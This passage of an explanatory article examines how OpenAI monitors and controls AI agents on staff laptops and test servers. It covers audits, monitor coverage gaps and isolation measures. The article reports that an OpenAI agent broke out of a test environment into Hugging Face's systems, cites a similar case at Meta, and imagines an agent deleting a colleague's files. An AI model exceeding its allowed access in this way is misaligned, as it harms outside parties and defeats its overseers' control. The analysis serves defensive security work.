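The May attack shows that a managed device can still lack an important setting. OpenAI was already introducing settings that would have prevented the malicious download, but it was doing so in phases and had not reached the two devices. The share of staff devices with up-to-date settings would therefore be more informative than OpenAI's promise about managed devices, but the company's account of the attack doesn't include that figure.

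OpenAI uses outside auditors. Its governance framework cites ISO 27001 certification, which covers how a company manages information security, and SOC 2 Type II audits, which test whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of time. These checks make it less likely that the stated controls are not actually in place. But they are general standards that thousands of companies meet, and neither requires an auditor to count the agents on staff laptops or measure what share of their traffic a monitor reads.

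Rein and Kaufman's exercise came much closer to that question. Its full results are in a 61-page report for OpenAI's staff. The far shorter public version gives the estimated coverage but leaves out most of the evidence behind it. OpenAI has also arranged another outside test, announcing in November that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use its models to look for weaknesses in its defences. That was a plan, so it isn't yet evidence that the defences work.

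Former staff have given a less favourable picture. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that employees had raised concerns about security practices since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The sources are anonymous, and complaints from several years ago may not describe the company today. The article also reports that OpenAI had found a recording device in an executive conference room. RAND warns that a few spoken sentences can give away a research idea. If so, even perfect control of laptops would not prevent leaks through overheard or recorded conversations.

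### How much attention laptops deserve

Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reports that an OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face in July 2026, and that the incident began in a test environment on servers, not on a staff laptop. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes a similar case at Meta, caused by an outside testing company's mistake in setting up a test.

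These cases suggest that laboratories should start with their training and test servers when guarding against overstepping by the most capable models. Laboratories test new models there before they know how the models behave, and sometimes ask them to carry out attacks. OpenAI seems to have followed this reasoning after the July incident, when it paused some work on its research clusters, stopped reinforcement-learning training on its latest models for two weeks and strengthened the isolation of its test environments.

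But a few published incidents can't show how the risk is split between servers and laptops. A break-in at another company is hard to keep quiet, because the victim may announce it first, as Hugging Face did. If an agent on a researcher's laptop deleted a colleague's files, the laboratory would have little reason to tell anyone.

Staff also use their laptops to run jobs on the servers, so the two are not entirely separate. A laboratory can reduce the risk this creates without monitoring everything on the laptop. It can issue credentials that expire after a few hours, require a second person to approve changes to test environments, and block unrecognised programs from using internal models. The last measure would annoy researchers who build their own tools, but they are also the most likely to have the custom setups that OpenAI's monitoring missed in March.

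The lesson for ordinary employers is different, because they have no training clusters to protect and their staff run agents mostly on laptops. They also can't inspect a hosted model's internal activity or reasoning as OpenAI can. The nearest equivalent is to give staff a company account for hosted models and route its requests through a server that logs them. That could produce a coverage figure as high as OpenAI's, but the figure would leave out any use of personal subscriptions or local models.
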